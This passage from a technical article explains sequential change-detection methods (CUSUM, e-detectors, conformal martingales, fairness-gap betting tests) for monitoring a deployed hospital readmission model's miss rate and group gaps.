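The ARL grows exponentially with the limit, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. The SAS figures for one-sided charts show how well this works for a one-standard-deviation shift, where I is 0.5:

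| Limit h | Guaranteed ARL, e^h | Actual ARL | h/I | Actual delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55 | 335 | 8 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 148 | 931 | 10 | 10.4 |

Raising the limit by one multiplies the ARL by 2.8, close to e, and adds two observations of delay. The actual ARL is about six times the guaranteed ARL, because most attempts last longer than the single observation that the proof allows for, and a total that reaches the limit usually overshoots it.

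### What the optimality theorems assume

*Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) reviews the main results. In 1971 Gary Lorden proved the lower bound of log(ARL)/I on the delay and showed that CUSUM reaches it as the ARL grows. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay at every ARL, as long as its alarm limit gives exactly that ARL.

Lorden's method turns any test whose chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α into a control chart. A fresh copy of the test starts at every observation, and the chart raises an alarm as soon as any copy does. Lorden showed that the chart has an ARL of at least 1/α and that, if the change is there from the start, it detects the change on average at least as fast as a single copy. Applying this method to the standard sequential likelihood-ratio test gives CUSUM.

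Both theorems assume independent observations and exact knowledge of the distributions before and after the change. They also concern only the worst case. Bartroff and Tartakovsky cite a proof that Shiryaev–Roberts is optimal for changes in the distant future. The two charts differ so little that most teams can choose whichever is more convenient. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) proves that the same logarithmic relation holds for bounded data with an unknown distribution.

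Knowing the distribution after the change requires knowing the size of the change, and a bad guess can make detection much slower. *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2024), a study led by FDA researchers, simulated a performance metric that fell by 0.6 standard deviations. The allowance for a drop of this size should be k = 0.3, but the study tried 0.6 and 1. With k = 1 and a limit of 4, the running total tends to fall even after the change, so the alarm goes off only after a chance run of unusually low values. This took 184 days on average, with about 8,200 days between false alarms. By a standard approximation, a chart with k = 0.3 and the same false-alarm rate would need about 39 days.

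A team that can't guess the size of the change can run two or three CUSUMs tuned to different sizes and split the allowed false-alarm rate between them. It can also use a generalised likelihood ratio chart, which tries every size of change and every change point and keeps the best fit. This chart needs much more computing and must store past data. Wang and Xie give the amount of data to keep as log(ARL)/I, where I is calculated for the smallest change of interest. In the running example, with an ARL of two years and a change to 22% as the smallest of interest, that is about 9,500 readmitted patients.

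### The readmission model

For a miss rate that goes from 20% to 30%,

I = 0.30 × log(0.30/0.20) + 0.70 × log(0.70/0.80) ≈ 0.028.

For the two-year ARL of 109,500 readmitted patients, the guaranteed limit is log(109,500) = 11.6. The delay is then about 11.6/0.0282 = 412 readmitted patients, or 2.7 days of outcomes, plus the label lag.

This limit is far stricter than it needs to be, and an exact calculation is easy. The log-likelihood ratios are 0.405 for a missed patient and −0.134 for a flagged one, a ratio of almost exactly 3 to −1. So the chart can add 3 points for each missed patient, subtract 1 for each flagged patient and never go below zero. (Strictly, these scores are optimal for a rise to 30.5%.) With a limit of H points, the total is a Markov chain, a process whose next value depends only on its current one. If E(s) is the expected number of patients until a false alarm when the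 total is s, then

E(s) = 1 + 0.2 × E(s + 3) + 0.8 × E(max(s − 1, 0)),

with E(s) = 0 once s reaches H. That gives one linear equation for each value of s below H, and E(0) is the ARL. For H = 56 it comes to 109,400 patients, or 729 days. Putting 0.3 and 0.7 in place of 0.2 and 0.8 gives the delay for a rise to 30%, which is 247 patients, or 1.6 days.

In log-likelihood units, 56 points is about 7.9, so the e^h bound guarantees an ARL of only about 2,600. The true ARL is 42 times that. A team that used the limit needed to guarantee its target ARL, 11.6 or 83 points, would get one false alarm about every 89 years when it had asked for one every two years. Detection would take 135 more patients, or a little under a day longer.

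Wang and Xie also state that the delay is never shorter than h/I, but their proof drops a negative term. Here the chart gains an average of 0.2 points per patient and the limit is 56, so h/I is 280 patients. The delay is only 247 patients because the chart never goes below zero.

A busy hospital could reasonably use the simplest chart, the Shewhart chart, instead of the CUSUM. Suppose the team counts the misses among each day's 150 readmitted patients and raises an alarm at 46 or more. The table compares the two charts in days of outcomes.

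| True miss rate | Daily count, limit 46 | CUSUM, limit 56 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (the ARL) | 784 | 729 |
| 22% | 117 | 71 |
| 25% | 15 | 7.3 |
| 30% | 2.2 | 1.6 |

A rise to 30% is about three standard deviations of the daily miss rate, so CUSUM detects it only half a day sooner. CUSUM is clearly better for smaller rises. A CUSUM tuned to a rise to 22% would do better still, detecting that rise after 21 days of outcomes instead of 71.

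When the observations take continuous values, software divides the range of the running total into small steps or solves the equivalent integral equation, as SAS and JMP's *Statistical Details for Average Run Length* (2026) describe. Knoth's free R package, described in *Statistical Process Control* (2024), finds the limit for a chosen ARL. The FDA's AIM-CU tool, presented at a meeting of the optics society SPIE, picks CUSUM settings from an acceptable false-alarm rate and estimates the detection delay.

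A team can set the limit for any chart by simulation. It generates many streams from the baseline, records how long each runs before its first false alarm, and adjusts the limit until the average run length (ARL) matches the target. The standard deviation of run lengths is about as large as their mean, as in an exponential distribution, so 1,000 simulated runs give the ARL to within about 3% (one standard error).

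### The limit with the lowest cost

If the hospital can put a price on false alarms and on delay, it can calculate the ARL instead of choosing it. (Wang and Xie describe the aim as minimising a multiple of the delay minus the ARL. That can't select a limit, because the ARL grows so much faster than the delay that a higher limit eventually always looks better.) What the hospital wants to minimise is its average cost per case:

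c_F / ARL + ρ × c_D × log(ARL) / I.

Here c_F is the cost of a false alarm, ρ is the rate of harmful changes per case, and c_D is the cost of each case that arrives between the change and the alarm. Setting the derivative with respect to the ARL to zero gives

ARL = c_F × I / (ρ × c_D).

Suppose a false alarm costs $5,000 and each readmitted patient during the delay costs $100. The change adds one miss for every ten readmitted patients, which works out to $1,000 per additional miss. With one harmful change and 54,750 readmitted patients a year, the best ARL is about 77,000 cases, or 514 days. The label lag doesn't affect this answer, because no choice of limit can shorten it. The amount by which log(ARL)/I overstates the delay doesn't affect it either, because that amount is roughly constant.

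The ARL does not need to be exactly optimal. The two-year ARL from the staff-time calculation costs about $200 a year more than the optimum of 514 days. An ARL ten times the optimum adds about $5,000 a year, and one a tenth of it adds about $24,000. A hospital that is unsure of its costs should therefore lean towards a limit that gives a longer ARL.

The formula also weakens the case for giving most of the false-alarm budget to the charts with the least data. The best ARL in days doesn't depend on the number of patients, because the delay in the small group lasts twenty times as many days but affects one-twentieth as many patients a day. If the costs per patient and the rate of changes are the same, the small group's chart should also have an ARL of 514 days. Giving that group more of the budget needs another reason, for example that its patients already get worse care.

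### What breaks the calculation

All these limits depend on the baseline. Suppose the hospital estimates its baseline miss rate at 20% and sets the limit at 56 points, but the true rate is slightly different:

| True baseline miss rate | Actual ARL |
|---|---|
| 19% | 7.8 years |
| 20% | 2 years |
| 21% | 7 months |

An estimate from 1,000 readmitted patients has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, so errors of this size are common. With 10,000 patients the standard error is 0.4 points, and if the true rate is 0.4 points above the estimate, the ARL falls to about 14 months. Simulating from the same baseline data can't reveal the problem, because the simulation contains the same error. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023) note in *E-detectors* that many common methods need a high-quality simulator or a long baseline history to produce a valid limit.

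Because the required limit grows only with the logarithm of the ARL, raising it from 56 to 67 points is enough to restore the two-year ARL even if the true baseline is 21%. The chart then needs about 55 more readmitted patients, or nine more hours, to detect a rise to 30%.

Correlation over time also makes false alarms more frequent. Misses may cluster because patients on the same ward share a problem that the model has no data on. If the correlation between consecutive outcomes is 0.1, the ARL falls from two years to roughly six and a half months, even though the average miss rate is still 20%. If a fault in the data feed enters every patient twice, the chart counts the same evidence twice and gives a false alarm about every 13 days. Wang and Xie note that the theory can be extended to dependent data, but the likelihood ratios then have to come from a model that includes the dependence.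 It is simpler to keep the chart and find its limit by simulation, resampling whole weeks of baseline data, which preserves most of the correlation.

Seasonal variation affects the ARL even when it averages out. If the baseline miss rate is 19% for half the year and 21% for the other half, the ARL is about 13 months, because the half-year at 21% adds far more false alarms than the half-year at 19% removes. Feng and colleagues suggest modelling the expected value of each observation and charting the difference from it. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* notes that there is no formula for the limits when the expected probability differs from case to case, so they usually have to come from simulation.

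Limits calculated for normally distributed data can also give more false alarms than expected on other metrics. Prathapan and colleagues applied the same CUSUM settings to normally distributed data and to a simulated classifier's daily AUC, which had the same mean and standard deviation. Detection delays were similar, but false alarm rates differed. With k = 1 and a limit of 4, the average time between false alarms was about 8,200 days for the normal data and 1,040 for the AUC. With k = 0.6, raising the limit from 4 to 5 tripled the time for the normal data, from 404 days to 1,251, but barely changed it for the AUC, from 468 to 474. The paper doesn't explain this, but possible reasons are that daily AUC values have a long lower tail or that the classifier's true average differed between simulation runs. Either way, the limit for a metric like this should come from its own baseline data.

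A gradual change takes longer to detect. Suppose the miss rate climbs steadily from 20% to 30% over 100 days. The running total tends to fall until the rate passes 25% on day 50, so an earlier alarm requires a chance cluster of misses. Such clusters become common as the rate approaches 25%, and the alarm comes after roughly 40 days of outcomes on average. By then the model has missed about 120 extra patients, compared with about 25 for a sudden jump to 30%. The formula log(ARL)/I doesn't cover this case, but the delay under a steady drift can be calculated with Knoth's software for normally distributed data and by simulation for any other kind.

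## Alarm limits that hold without a known distribution

The hospital's CUSUM limit assumes that the baseline is known exactly, and an error of one percentage point in the miss rate can cut the ARL from two years to seven months. A newer group of methods requires the team to claim only that an average is at most some value, for example that the model misses at most 20% of readmitted patients. The false-alarm guarantee then holds for every stream for which the claim is true.

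### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains these methods as a betting game. Suppose someone who doubts the hospital's claim starts with $1 and bets on a miss before each outcome arrives. If the chance of a miss is 20%, fair odds are 4 to 1. The bettor always stakes one-eighth of their current money, so each missed patient multiplies it by 1.5 and each flagged patient multiplies it by 0.875.

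At a miss rate of 20%, the expected multiplier is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1. At any lower rate it is below 1, so the bettor can't expect to make money while the claim is true. If the miss rate rises to 30%, the bettor's money typically doubles about every 25 readmitted patients.

The multipliers are the likelihood ratios for a rise from 20% to 30%, but the argument works without a likelihood. Shin and colleagues use the same bet for any loss between 0 and 1. If the claim is that the average loss is at most m, and the bettor stakes a share λ of the money, a loss of x multiplies the money by

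1 + λ × (x/m − 1).

Ville's inequality turns this into a test. If the claim is true, the chance that the bettor ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. A bettor who stops on reaching $20 has an expected final wealth of at most $1, and a chance above 5% of finishing with $20 would push that above $1. An e-process is any running measure of evidence whose expected value, when nothing has changed, is at most one whenever the observer chooses to stop. If a claim covers such varied distributions that no useful bet is fair under all of them, the bettor can play a separate game against each distribution and count only the lowest wealth.

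The same bets give a confidence sequence for the miss rate. For each possible value m, a separate bettor bets against the claim that the miss rate is at most m. When a bettor reaches $20, the team rules out that value of m, and the smallest value left is a lower bound on the miss rate. The bound can exceed the true rate only if the bettor for the true rate reaches $20, which has a probability of at most 5% however often the team checks.

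### An alarm limit that needs no simulation

A single bettor who starts on launch day is slow to detect a later change. While the miss rate stays at 20%, the bettor's typical wealth shrinks by about 2.5% per patient. After a year at that rate, so little is left that if the miss rate rose to 30%, the wealth would take about another 11 months of outcomes to reach $20.

An e-detector avoids this by adding new money. The Shiryaev–Roberts recursion does exactly this if its running number is read as wealth: the bettor gets another dollar before each patient and stakes one-eighth of the total. Five patients might go like this:

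| Patient | Result | Calculation | Total | Dollars put in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flagged | (0 + 1) × 0.875 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 2 | missed | (0.88 + 1) × 1.5 | 2.81 | 2 |
| 3 | missed | (2.81 + 1) × 1.5 | 5.72 | 3 |
| 4 | flagged | (5.72 + 1) × 0.875 | 5.88 | 4 |
| 5 | flagged | (5.88 + 1) × 0.875 | 6.02 | 5 |

The alarm limit follows from the last column. No bet is favourable while the claim is true, so the expected total when the bettor stops is at most the expected number of dollars put in, which is the expected number of patients so far. If the team raises an alarm when the total reaches A, the total at that moment is at least A, so the expected number of patients before a false alarm is also at least A. The hospital can therefore set the limit without simulation, at 109,500 for an ARL of two years.

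This limit isn't very conservative. If the miss rate is exactly 20%, the ARL equals the average total at the alarm. The last patient can multiply the total by at most 1.5, so the ARL must be between two and three years. By a standard approximation, the worst-case average delay in detecting a rise to 30% is about 270 readmitted patients. The CUSUM's delay is 247 with its exactly calculated limit and about 380 with the limit that its own simple guarantee requires.

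The guarantee requires each patient's chance of being missed to be at most 20%, given everything that happened before, but the observations need not be independent. Clustering can break this condition. With a correlation of 0.1 between consecutive outcomes, the chance of a miss right after another miss is 28%, even though the average is still 20%. To keep the guarantee, the hospital would have to claim "at most 28%", and the chart would then barely react to a rise to 30%. Duplicate records are worse, because the second copy of a missed patient is certain to be another miss.

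The size of the stake determines which changes the chart detects quickly. A monitoring team that doesn't know what change to expect can split each dollar among several bettors with different stakes, because an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. Shin and colleagues did this to test the claim that the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, lost by at least one point per game on average. They used eight seasons of scores and an alarm limit of 1,000 games. The Shiryaev–Roberts version raised an alarm in March 2015, during the season when LeBron James returned. The CUSUM version, with the same limit, raised one in February 2016.

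### The risk test

Podkopaev and Ramdas build a test from two confidence bounds. Before launch, the team measures the model's average loss on a labelled baseline sample and calculates an upper bound U, which has a probability of at most δ₁ of being too low. After launch, it keeps a running lower bound L(t) on the average loss in use. This is a confidence sequence, and the probability that it is ever too high is at most δ₂. The team raises an alarm when

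L(t) > U + tolerance.

For a relative tolerance of one quarter, the right-hand side becomes 1.25 × U. If the true loss is within the tolerance, an alarm can occur only if at least one bound is wrong, so the false-alarm probability is at most δ₁ + δ₂. Podkopaev and Ramdas usually set δ₁ and δ₂ equal.

The loss must have a known range. Errors counted as 0 or 1 qualify, as does the Brier score, the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. Logarithmic loss doesn't, because one confident mistake can make it arbitrarily large. The betting lower bound also assumes that the average loss stays constant after launch. If the average may drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas use an empirical-Bernstein lower bound, which estimates the spread of the losses from the data and bounds the average over all cases since launch.

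They tried the test on simulated data with two overlapping classes, using 1,000 baseline cases, up to 2,000 new cases and a tolerance of five percentage points for the rise in error rate. Positives made up 25% of the baseline, and the best possible classifier for that share had an error rate of about 12.7%. The error rate rose as positives became more common, and the rise exceeded the tolerance when they reached about 44% of cases. The test detected large shifts reliably, and the betting bound needed fewer cases to do so than Hoeffding's inequality. But using an upper bound on the baseline error rate added about 2.5 points to the effective tolerance. Shifts that raised positives to between 44% and about 53% therefore counted as harmful but were unlikely to raise an alarm, however much data arrived.

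In the image experiments, Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a network trained on clean handwritten digits on corrupted ones. With a tolerance of ten points, only the "translate" corruption, which moves the digit within the image, was consistently harmful over 50 runs. They consider it the least harmful corruption to a human eye. They also tested a model that outputs a set of possible labels for colour photographs and is designed to leave out the right label at most 10% of the time. With a tolerance of five points, only the heaviest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful. The results support monitoring loss instead of inputs, since every corruption changes the images but few were consistently harmful. They are weaker evidence about change detection, because the corruption was there from the first image.

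### Starting a new test at each time

One of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations shows how slowly the average error rate since launch reacts after a good period. The share of positives started at 25% and rose by ten points every 200 cases. The current error rate passed the tolerance after 400 cases, but the average since launch didn't pass it until about case 940. The extra 2.5 points for baseline uncertainty raised the threshold further, and the average passed it only around case 1,320.

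The delay is much longer at the hospital. Suppose it has 10,000 baseline patients. This adds 1.4 points to a five-point tolerance, so the lower bound on the miss rate has to exceed 26.4%. If the miss rate stays at 20% for a year and then jumps to 30%, the average since launch takes another 649 days to reach 26.4%, and the lower bound takes even longer.

Lorden's method of starting a new test at every observation solves this. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest it for their risk test but don't report experiments with it.

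In practice, the hospital should make δ₂ much smaller than δ₁ rather than setting them equal. All the tests share one baseline bound, so the ARL is at least (1 − δ₁)/δ₂, and a long ARL requires only δ₂ to be tiny. With δ₁ at 2.5%, the hospital can keep its 1.4-point margin and set δ₂ at about 1 in 112,000. It can also avoid running thousands of tests side by side by putting m = 26.4% into the betting formula and using the e-detector recursion, which stores a single number. This setup detects the rise to 30% after about 11 days of outcomes instead of more than 649.

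The baseline bound still has a 2.5% chance of being too low. If it is, false alarms could occur much more often than planned until someone re-estimates the baseline.

### ARL or false-alarm probability

An alarm limit on an e-detector prevents false alarms from being concentrated early in monitoring, which a guarantee on average run length (ARL) alone allows. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that with a limit of A, the chance of a false alarm within any period is at most the period's average length divided by A. This holds even if the team decides during monitoring when the period ends. Conversely, the paper proves that every alarm rule with this property is equivalent to some e-detector with a limit of A.

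A limit on the chance of a false alarm over any period fixed in advance may not hold when early results affect how long someone watches, and people tend to watch a model for longer when its early results look odd. In one of Ramdas's examples, the chance of a false alarm within t observations is at most t/10 for every fixed t, and the ARL is 11.5. There is a 50% chance of an alarm within the first five observations, and an observer can tell from the first observation whether one will come. An observer who watches for five observations if it will, and stops after one if it won't, watches for three on average and sees a false alarm 50% of the time. With an e-detector and a limit of 10, that chance would be at most 30%.

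The protection against early false alarms can delay detection if the model is faulty from the first day. Ramdas compares charts for normal data with an ARL of 100. One allows a 10% chance of a false alarm at the first observation and is stricter afterwards. If the mean has already risen by one standard deviation, this chart detects the change at the first observation 39% of the time. No e-detector with a limit of 100 can do so more than 9.2% of the time. But this chart has a worst-case average delay of 11.5 observations, compared with 10.8 for an ordinary Shewhart chart. Giving a CUSUM a head start has a similar benefit and drawback.

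E-detectors don't cap the probability of a false alarm over the life of the model. A team that needs such a cap can get it with a small change to the recursion. Instead of a new dollar for each patient, the bettor gets 1/(n × (n + 1)) dollars before patient n. These amounts add up to one dollar over all time, so Ville's inequality applies, and an alarm limit of 20 keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5%.

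The drawback is that a bettor who starts late has very little to bet. The table gives the average number of days of outcomes needed to detect a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 30%. The figures are approximate, and those in the first two rows are worst cases.

| Monitor | All patients | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, exact limit for a two-year ARL | 1.6 | 19 |
| E-detector, ARL of at least two years | 1.8 | 22 |
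| False-alarm probability of 5%, change after one year | 4.7 | 65 |
| False-alarm probability of 5%, change after ten years | 5.8 | 87 |

For all patients, the cap delays detection by three or four days, which a hospital might accept if a false alarm meant taking the model out of use. For the small group, it delays detection by six weeks or more. A hospital that can tolerate one false alarm in two years has little reason to accept that delay, so an ARL is the better choice for most charts.

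### When nobody can state the baseline

The methods so far need a claim about the baseline, such as "at most 20%". Saha and Ramdas remove this requirement by running a separate e-detector for every possible baseline and tracking the lowest total. If nothing changes, one of the candidates is the true baseline, and the usual guarantee holds for its total. The lowest total can't be higher than that one, so a limit of A still gives an ARL of at least A. The chance of a false alarm within the first m observations is again at most m/A.

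After a change, no single candidate fits both the old and the new data. The detector therefore needs enough data from before the change to rule out candidates close to the new behaviour. Saha and Ramdas prove that the delay approaches log(ARL)/I for long ARLs if the period before the change is much longer than log(ARL). If the model was already faulty at launch, the fault becomes part of the baseline and there is no change to detect.

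They also give a version that caps the false-alarm probability. Its likely delay grows roughly with the logarithm of the time of the change.

Neither version includes a tolerance, and both react to improvements as well as deterioration. The main versions assume that all the data before the change are independent and come from one distribution, so a seasonal pattern counts as a change. The exact versions also require a lot of computation, because they update every past starting point at each new observation. After two years, the hospital would be updating about 109,500 starting points for every readmitted patient.

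### Comparing new cases with earlier ones

Conformal test martingales do not require a known baseline distribution. The monitor scores how well the model's prediction fitted the outcome in each case, then ranks the newest score among all those so far. If the cases all come from one distribution, every rank is equally likely. A bettor who profits because low ranks are unusually frequent therefore has evidence that the distribution has changed.

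Podkopaev and Ramdas tested this approach on their simulated classes, with 50 runs for each scenario. When 75% of cases were positive from the start, instead of the 25% that the classifier was built for, the monitor could not detect the problem because the data never changed. When 100 ordinary cases came first, only a small share of runs raised an alarm, although the shift lowered accuracy by more than ten points. A slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one produced similar results. Even after a real change, the evidence can fade as the new cases become the group against which the monitor ranks later ones. The comparison with the risk test is somewhat unfair, since that test had 1,000 labelled baseline cases and the conformal monitor had 100 at most. But the conformal method itself cannot separate harmful changes from harmless ones, even with more baseline data.

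PITMonitor, presented in *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026), applies the idea to the calibration of models that predict a whole distribution, such as a range of possible blood pressures with their probabilities. For each case, the monitor calculates the probability that the model gave to values up to the actual outcome. This probability is called the probability integral transform (PIT). If the model is calibrated, PITs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and if it is overconfident, too many are close to 0 or 1.

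PITMonitor ranks each new probability integral transform (PIT) value among the earlier ones and bets on the ranks that have been most common so far. It caps the false-alarm probability with shrinking weights of 1/(n × (n + 1)). The model doesn't have to be well calibrated to begin with, because the monitor detects only changes in the pattern of PITs.

Farran compared PITMonitor, with false alarms capped at 5%, with the seven drift detectors in the software library river at their default settings. The comparison used 10,000 simulated streams for a neural network that predicts a number, each with 2,500 observations before the change and 2,500 after. The change was abrupt, gradual, or local at first and then spreading. The table gives the share of streams with a false alarm before the change, and the detection rate and average delay in observations for each kind of change.

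| Detector | False alarms | Abrupt | Gradual | Local, spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2%, 77 | 96.2%, 189 | 96.2%, 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1%, 27 | 99.1%, 27 | 99.1%, 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 94.0%, 60 | 94.0%, 168 | 52.5%, 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8%, 405 | 90.0%, 666 | 22.0%, 2,050 |
| EDDM | 91.3% | 8.7%, 344 | 8.7%, 562 | 1.6%, 1,759 |
| KSWIN | 97% | 2.9%, 16 | 2.8%, 172 | 2.8%, 656 |
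| Page–Hinkley | 99.6% | 0.4%, 1 | 0.4%, 6 | 0.4%, 70 |

The seventh detector, HDDM_W, also raised false alarms on more than 89% of streams.

ADWIN, which keeps a window of recent data and adjusts its length, beat PITMonitor on every measure. For both detectors, detections and false alarms add up to 100%, so each caught every change on the streams where it hadn't already raised a false alarm. The detection rates therefore barely help to compare them, and the real difference is the delay. ADWIN's lead may be understated, because river's version checks for a change only every 32 observations by default. Its first check after the change came about 27 observations later, which matches its delay for both the abrupt and the gradual change.

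PITMonitor's advantage is that it guarantees at most a 5% probability of a false alarm over the whole stream. That probability had already reached 3.8% in the first 2,500 observations, so it can rise by at most about 1.2 percentage points, however long monitoring continues. ADWIN limits false alarms only within one window. If its false alarms continued at the same rate, the probability of at least one would pass 5% after about 14,000 observations. That rate still corresponds to an ARL of roughly 280,000 observations, so a team that can tolerate an occasional false alarm would do better with ADWIN on streams like these. The experiment didn't test the case PITMonitor is designed for, where the model's uncertainty estimates become wrong but its errors stay the same size.

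The high false-alarm rates at the bottom of the table come from default settings, so they don't show that the methods are useless. Page–Hinkley is a form of CUSUM, and Farran could have given it any chosen ARL by calibrating its limit on baseline data.

PITMonitor also reacts to improvements in calibration, and its bets adapt slowly after a long stable period, so a late change may fade before the evidence reaches the limit. A change after 2,500 observations does not fully expose these weaknesses.

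### The cost in delay when a parametric model is right

In the hospital example, the distribution-free limit delays the alarm by about 20 readmitted patients, or three to four hours. This is a favourable case, because outcomes that are either 0 or 1 have only one unknown, the miss rate, and the stake suited the change that actually occurred.

Shin and colleagues measured the cost of not knowing the size of the change. In their simulation, a rate went from 50% to 60%, and the target ARL was 500. A CUSUM that knew the new rate had a worst-case average delay of 91 observations. A generalised likelihood ratio chart, which knew only that the new rate was between 51% and 99%, needed 124. The Shiryaev–Roberts e-detector had the same limited information and an uncalibrated limit of 500, and its worst case fell between these two. So it was at most about a third slower than the ideal chart, and for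 later changes it was often faster. (The comparison may flatter it slightly. All runs stopped by observation 1,000, and if the calibration runs did too, the other charts had a true ARL of about 630. That would fit the CUSUM's delay, which a standard approximation puts at 84 for an ARL of 500.)

Not knowing the variance slows detection mainly when the change is large. For normally distributed data, Saha and Ramdas compare a detector that allows any variance with one that learns the variance from the data before the change. For a long ARL and a shift of d standard deviations, the evidence per observation is ½ log(1 + d²) for the first and ½d² for the second. The detector that allows any variance therefore takes about 12% longer for a shift of half a standard deviation, 44% longer for one standard deviation and two and a half times as long for two. Large shifts take few observations to detect,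 so the extra delay is usually short.

Detecting a rise in rare errors takes much longer if the method uses only the fact that losses lie between 0 and 1, as Hoeffding's inequality does. When a false-positive rate doubles from 2% to 4%, such a method gains 0.0008 units of evidence per case, compared with 0.0079 for the exact likelihood, so detection takes about ten times as long. The betting formula avoids this delay because, with the right stake, its multipliers for 0-or-1 outcomes are the exact likelihood ratios.

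## Monitoring the gap between two groups

The charts so far track one rate at a time, such as the overall miss rate. A hospital checking whether its model serves two groups equally well has to track the difference between their rates, which takes more data and is easier to misread.

### Why a gap is noisier than a rate

The gap between two groups' miss rates is affected by chance errors in both rates. If each group supplies half of the readmitted patients, the gap has twice the standard error of the overall miss rate. Detecting a ten-point gap then takes about four times as many patients as detecting a ten-point rise in the overall rate. For the small group in the running example, which has 5% of the patients, detecting the gap takes about 21 times as many patients as detecting the overall rise.

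A month of outcomes covers 225 readmitted patients in the small group and 4,275 others. At a miss rate of 20%, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points for the small group's rate and 0.6 points for the others' rate. The standard error of the gap is also 2.7 points, and more data on the other patients would barely reduce it.

Many fairness metrics use the absolute value of the gap, which biases them upward. Chance differences in either direction count as a gap, so they don't cancel out over time. The table shows the average absolute gap the hospital would measure, in percentage points.

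| Outcomes in each measurement | No real gap | Real gap of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| One month | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Three months | 1.3 | 5.0 |

On a weekly chart, a real gap of five points raises the average weekly gap by only 1.9 points. The bias also varies with the number of patients. If discharges halve over a holiday, the average weekly gap for a perfectly fair model rises from 4.5 to 6.4 points, the same as for a real five-point gap with normal discharges. The equalized-odds gap has a larger bias because it is the larger of two absolute differences.

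A team can avoid the bias by charting the signed gap, for example the small group's miss rate minus everyone else's. Two one-sided charts then cover both directions.

### Charting the gap or charting each group

A chart of the gap between two groups can't replace charts of each group's own rate. A gap of ten points can open because the model got worse for one group or because it got better for the other. If the miss rate rises from 20% to 30% in both groups, the gap stays at zero even though the model misses many more patients.

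Monitoring the signed gap has the advantage that anything that moves both rates by the same number of points, such as a seasonal pattern, cancels out. The team also doesn't need to know the baseline miss rate. The gap's variance is only about 5% larger than that of the small group's own miss rate, but with two groups of equal size, it would be twice that of either group's rate.

The combination of alarms tells an investigator where to start:

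| Small group's miss rate | Other patients' miss rate | Gap | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Alarm | Something specific to the small group, such as one clinic's data feed |
| Alarm | Alarm | No alarm | Something shared, such as a new model version or a moved cut-off |
| No alarm | Alarm for a fall | Alarm | An improvement that reached only the other patients |
| No alarm | No alarm | Alarm | Small moves in opposite directions, or a gap that was there from the start |

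These are only starting points, since a chart with no alarm may just be slower. If the false-alarm budget allows only two charts, charting each group's miss rate is the better choice, because together the two charts cover every case except the last.

### A betting test for the gap

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, test for a gap with the kind of bet that e-detectors use. The claim is that the two groups have the same average. In the hospital's case, each bet concerns one readmitted patient from each group. Let d be 1 if the model missed only the small group's patient, −1 if it missed only the other patient, and 0 otherwise. The bettor's money is multiplied by

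1 + λ × d,

where the bettor fixes the stake λ before seeing the pair. If the miss rates are equal, d averages zero and no choice of stake makes money on average. The auditor rejects the claim when $1 has grown to 1/α dollars, or $20 for a false-alarm probability of 5%. The same formula works for risk scores between 0 and 1, with d as the difference between the two scores.

The bettor learns the stake from earlier pairs with a method called the online Newton step. The stake starts at zero, and after each pair it becomes

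λ + 2.22 × z / (1 + the sum of all z² so far), where z = d / (1 + λ × d),

cut off at −½ and ½. (The paper prints this formula with signs that don't match its payoff.) Suppose the model misses only the small group's patient in the first pair. The formula gives 1.11, so the next stake is ½. If the model then misses only the other patient, the bettor loses half the money and the stake swings to −0.24. The swings shrink as the sum in the denominator grows. For miss rates of 30% and 20% the best fixed stake is 0.26, which turns $1 into $20 after about 225 pairs. A bettor who has to learn the stake needs perhaps twice as many.

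If an audit has to end early, the auditor can draw a random number U between 0 and 1 and reject if the money has reached U/α. With $8 at the end and α at 5%, this gives a 40% chance of rejection. The overall false-alarm probability stays at 5%, but the auditor can do this only once and can't collect more data afterwards.

**Unequal arrival.** The hospital has 19 other readmitted patients for every one in the small group. Chugg and colleagues have the bettor wait until both groups have new results, then use the average of any that have accumulated. By a rough calculation with the best permitted stake, the test detects the ten-point gap after about 17 days of outcomes, compared with about 30 days if it used one patient from each group and discarded the rest.

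**Uneven sampling.** An auditor may have to use records collected for another purpose, in which some kinds of patient are too common. The auditor then weights each result by that kind of patient's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. To keep the payoff from going negative, the bettor also divides the weighted difference by twice the largest possible weight. If that weight is 4, the divisor is 8. The upper bound on the test's expected duration grows with the square of the largest weight, so a very uneven sample can make the test much longer. The auditor must also know the true population shares, or at least how far off the estimates could be.

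To allow a gap of up to ε in either direction, the auditor splits the money between two bettors with payoffs of 1 + λ × (d − ε) and 1 + λ × (−d − ε), and rejects when either has multiplied their share by 2/α. The stake λ must never be negative, so it should be limited to between 0 and ½. Chugg and colleagues let it range from −½ to ½ as before, but a bettor with a negative stake makes money whenever the gap is smaller than the tolerance. With a tolerance of five points, such a test would reject a model with no gap at all after roughly a thousand pairs.

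For a true gap of Δ, the expected number of pairs is at most a constant times

1/(Δ − ε)² × log(1 / (α × (Δ − ε)²)).

Halving the excess over the tolerance therefore roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. At the best fixed stake, a ten-point gap takes about 1,100 pairs with a five-point tolerance, compared with 225 with no tolerance. The bound shows how the number of pairs scales, but it is too loose for planning because, with the constants in the proof, it allows about 103,000 pairs for a ten-point gap with no tolerance.

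### The experiments

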